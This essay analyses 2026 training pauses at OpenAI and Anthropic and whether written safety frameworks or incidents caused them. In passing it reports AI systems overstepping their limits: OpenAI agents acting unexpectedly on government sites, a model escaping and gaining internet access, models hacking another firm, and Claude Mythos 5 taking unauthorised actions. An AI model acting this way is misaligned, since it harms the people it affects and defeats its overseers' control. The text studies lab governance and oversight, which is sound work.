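OpenAI's agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, but these incidents probably didn't cause the pause. It started five days before OpenAI disclosed them on September 25, and Lotz also attributes it to the model that gained internet access. The incidents may have affected when OpenAI announced the pause. Early coverage pointed to them as the cause, with Condon reporting that OpenAI decided to pause just hours after the disclosure.

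OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had met the condition for resuming, because it didn't say which safeguards it needed or who else would have to be confident.

The main text of version 2 doesn't require a pause after an incident. OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI might also have had a duty to act if the escaped model was Critical, since Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development. The reports don't give the model's level and describe the pause as a response to the incident.

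In July, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September. Later that month, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training alone. Gao's statement was therefore too broad, since a company may be willing to pause unilaterally if the pause is short and it has an immediate problem to fix. Such a pause is still much less than stopping for as long as safety requires.

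### Anthropic's unannounced pauses

Anthropic also paused some training during the summer, though the public didn't hear about it until about the start of September. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the pauses covered some training environments, while the company added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its models. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing some new features.

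On August 19, after the incidents but before this disclosure, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's pauses began soon after the incidents, some of its training was probably on hold at the time or had been shortly before. Anthropic could argue that its pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, but readers in August would have wrongly thought that only OpenAI had slowed down. Public announcements are therefore an unreliable way to count pauses, and a company that announces its pauses promptly can look less safe than one that doesn't.

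### Anthropic's delay and its waiting rule

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He adds that the company acted "proactively" and not because of an incident.

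Anthropic's written policy also did not appear to require the delay, because neither of the two scenarios in which it must delay was likely to apply in November. Anthropic delayed voluntarily and probably lost ground to competitors by doing so. If it is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because its staff can keep improving existing models and preparing the next one during the delay.

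Anthropic's reassignment of staff supports its explanation. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. A company with an ordinary technical delay would want those people to fix the problem or prepare for the next run. Rojas also notes that the delay doesn't affect Anthropic's current models, so the company can keep selling them.

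The delay's weak point is how it will end. Amodei refers to a "higher standard of alignment and security", but in the passage announcing the delay he gives a date and no test for whether Anthropic has met that standard. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met the standard or just decided to stop waiting. A further postponement would be fairly strong evidence that Anthropic is applying the standard, since the company would be giving up more than it had planned.

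Amodei also announced that after training any future model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to Lotz, Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

The effect of the rule depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model makes Anthropic's researchers 20% faster, the work they do in 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose only 2.3 days.

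| Speed of research with the new model | Work lost by waiting 14 days |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days |

The rule therefore constrains Anthropic more as its models contribute more to research, which is also when the danger of a feedback loop is greatest. The delays would also come more often if progress accelerated. Anthropic would spend 16% of the time waiting if it trained a new frontier model every 90 days, and 47% if it trained one every 30 days. Even so, 14 days is short, and Anthropic could use the old model throughout the wait.

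The waiting rule is much easier to check than a promise to pause until a model is safe, because it has a fixed length and begins when training finishes. The METR staff working inside Anthropic could check it by comparing two dates. They would find it harder to decide what "advances the frontier" means and how to treat research that serves both safety and capability. Amodei called the rule experimental, so outsiders should count it as a promise only once Anthropic writes it into its policy and says how it can be changed.

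OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Lotz, they also proposed shared safety standards, and both companies acknowledged that slowing down weakens a company's competitive position.

### Sorting the pauses by cause

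| Pause | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training, after the Hugging Face attack | 2 weeks | Incident |
| Some of Anthropic's training, after the incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Incident |
| OpenAI's work on Astra below the new security bar | From August 7; varied by workload | Written rule |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Incident and written rule |
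| OpenAI's most capable models, from September 20 | 11 days | Incident |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | Discretion |

Some of these labels are uncertain. OpenAI held back its largest RL run while it raised security standards, and attributed the new standards to both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's results. The pause on Astra work also came soon after the attack, which must have made the test results more alarming. Still, only the Astra restrictions began with a model's result on a threshold written down in advance.

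The main advantage of a written rule is that it can make a company act before a model has done something it shouldn't have. OpenAI restricted Astra because of what the model might be able to do, before it had been involved in any known attack. Anthropic's delay in November was also preventive, but it depended on its leaders' judgement at the time. A different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from investors, could have decided not to delay.

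Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from a discretionary pause, because the company could have continued without breaking a rule or having to explain an accident. In the keep-or-break test, such a pause is evidence that the company values safety highly. But it doesn't show that the company would keep a promise it had come to regret, because the company wanted to pause.

### What would have happened without the rule

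OpenAI might have restricted Astra even if it had never written a framework, most obviously because of the Hugging Face attack. Its models had just hacked another firm, and it would have been reckless to continue as usual with one that was even better at hacking. Anthropic, for comparison, paused some training for several weeks after its own incidents, although in February it had removed its general promise to pause. Axios reports that OpenAI denied that its new safety measures were simply a reaction to the attack, but the company would probably have taken many of them even without a framework.

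Public pressure was building in August, so OpenAI had good reasons to look careful whether or not it had a framework. Several attorneys general had written to the company on August 4, three days before the Astra announcement. A news report republished on Rep. Lieu's website describes calls in Congress for new safety measures and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Siddiqui adds that former researchers had issued widely shared warnings and that some employees had resigned.

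The federal government seems to have had less influence. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", which suggests that OpenAI had already decided. The company also planned to have government agencies test the model. Officials were still working out how to review new models before release, so OpenAI may have hoped that acting voluntarily would lead to lighter rules. But Trump had little interest in forcing a slowdown, and said in late September that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes".

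A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation for the August restrictions. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, and a pause in training can free chips for paying customers. But Astra didn't go on sale until September 3, so demand for it can't explain the August restrictions, which came when OpenAI was also adding expensive monitoring. The shortage might have made the September pause less costly, if OpenAI could use the idle training chips to serve customers, but it doesn't explain why the pause began after a model had gained internet access.

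California's SB 53 may have given the written rule extra force, since it requires a company to follow its published framework. However, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes "go beyond current legal requirements" in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it meets those requirements. OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt was one of those extra practices and that the state couldn't enforce it. Its lawyers would still have had a reason to avoid testing that argument so soon after The Midas Project's complaint in February.

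The rule probably had its clearest effect on what OpenAI tested and disclosed. Because the framework defined a Critical threshold, OpenAI had to compare Astra with it, and a result near the threshold raised the question of what the company would do. OpenAI told the public the day after its staff reached their conclusion. It took much longer to disclose the two-week RL pause, which no threshold had triggered, and Anthropic took about a month to disclose its summer pauses. Without the rule, OpenAI would probably still have strengthened Astra's security, but it might have done so quietly and described the model at launch only as its best yet at cybersecurity.

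The rule may also have lengthened the delay, but nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. If OpenAI would have spent 20 of the 27 days on extra security anyway, the rule added one week. OpenAI's internal launch schedule from before August 6 would answer much of this question, and an embedded assessor could ask to see it.

OpenAI was under so many other pressures to pause that its partial pause should change an outsider's view of the company only a little. Suppose an outsider initially sees a 50% chance that OpenAI's commitment was sincere rather than symbolic. If a company with a sincere commitment would have made at least a partial pause 95% of the time, and one with a symbolic commitment 60% of the time because of the hack and the publicity, the pause raises the chance of sincerity to 61%. A complete halt would have raised it to 92% if sincere companies would have halted 60% of the time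 and symbolic ones only 5%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that OpenAI never halted completely.
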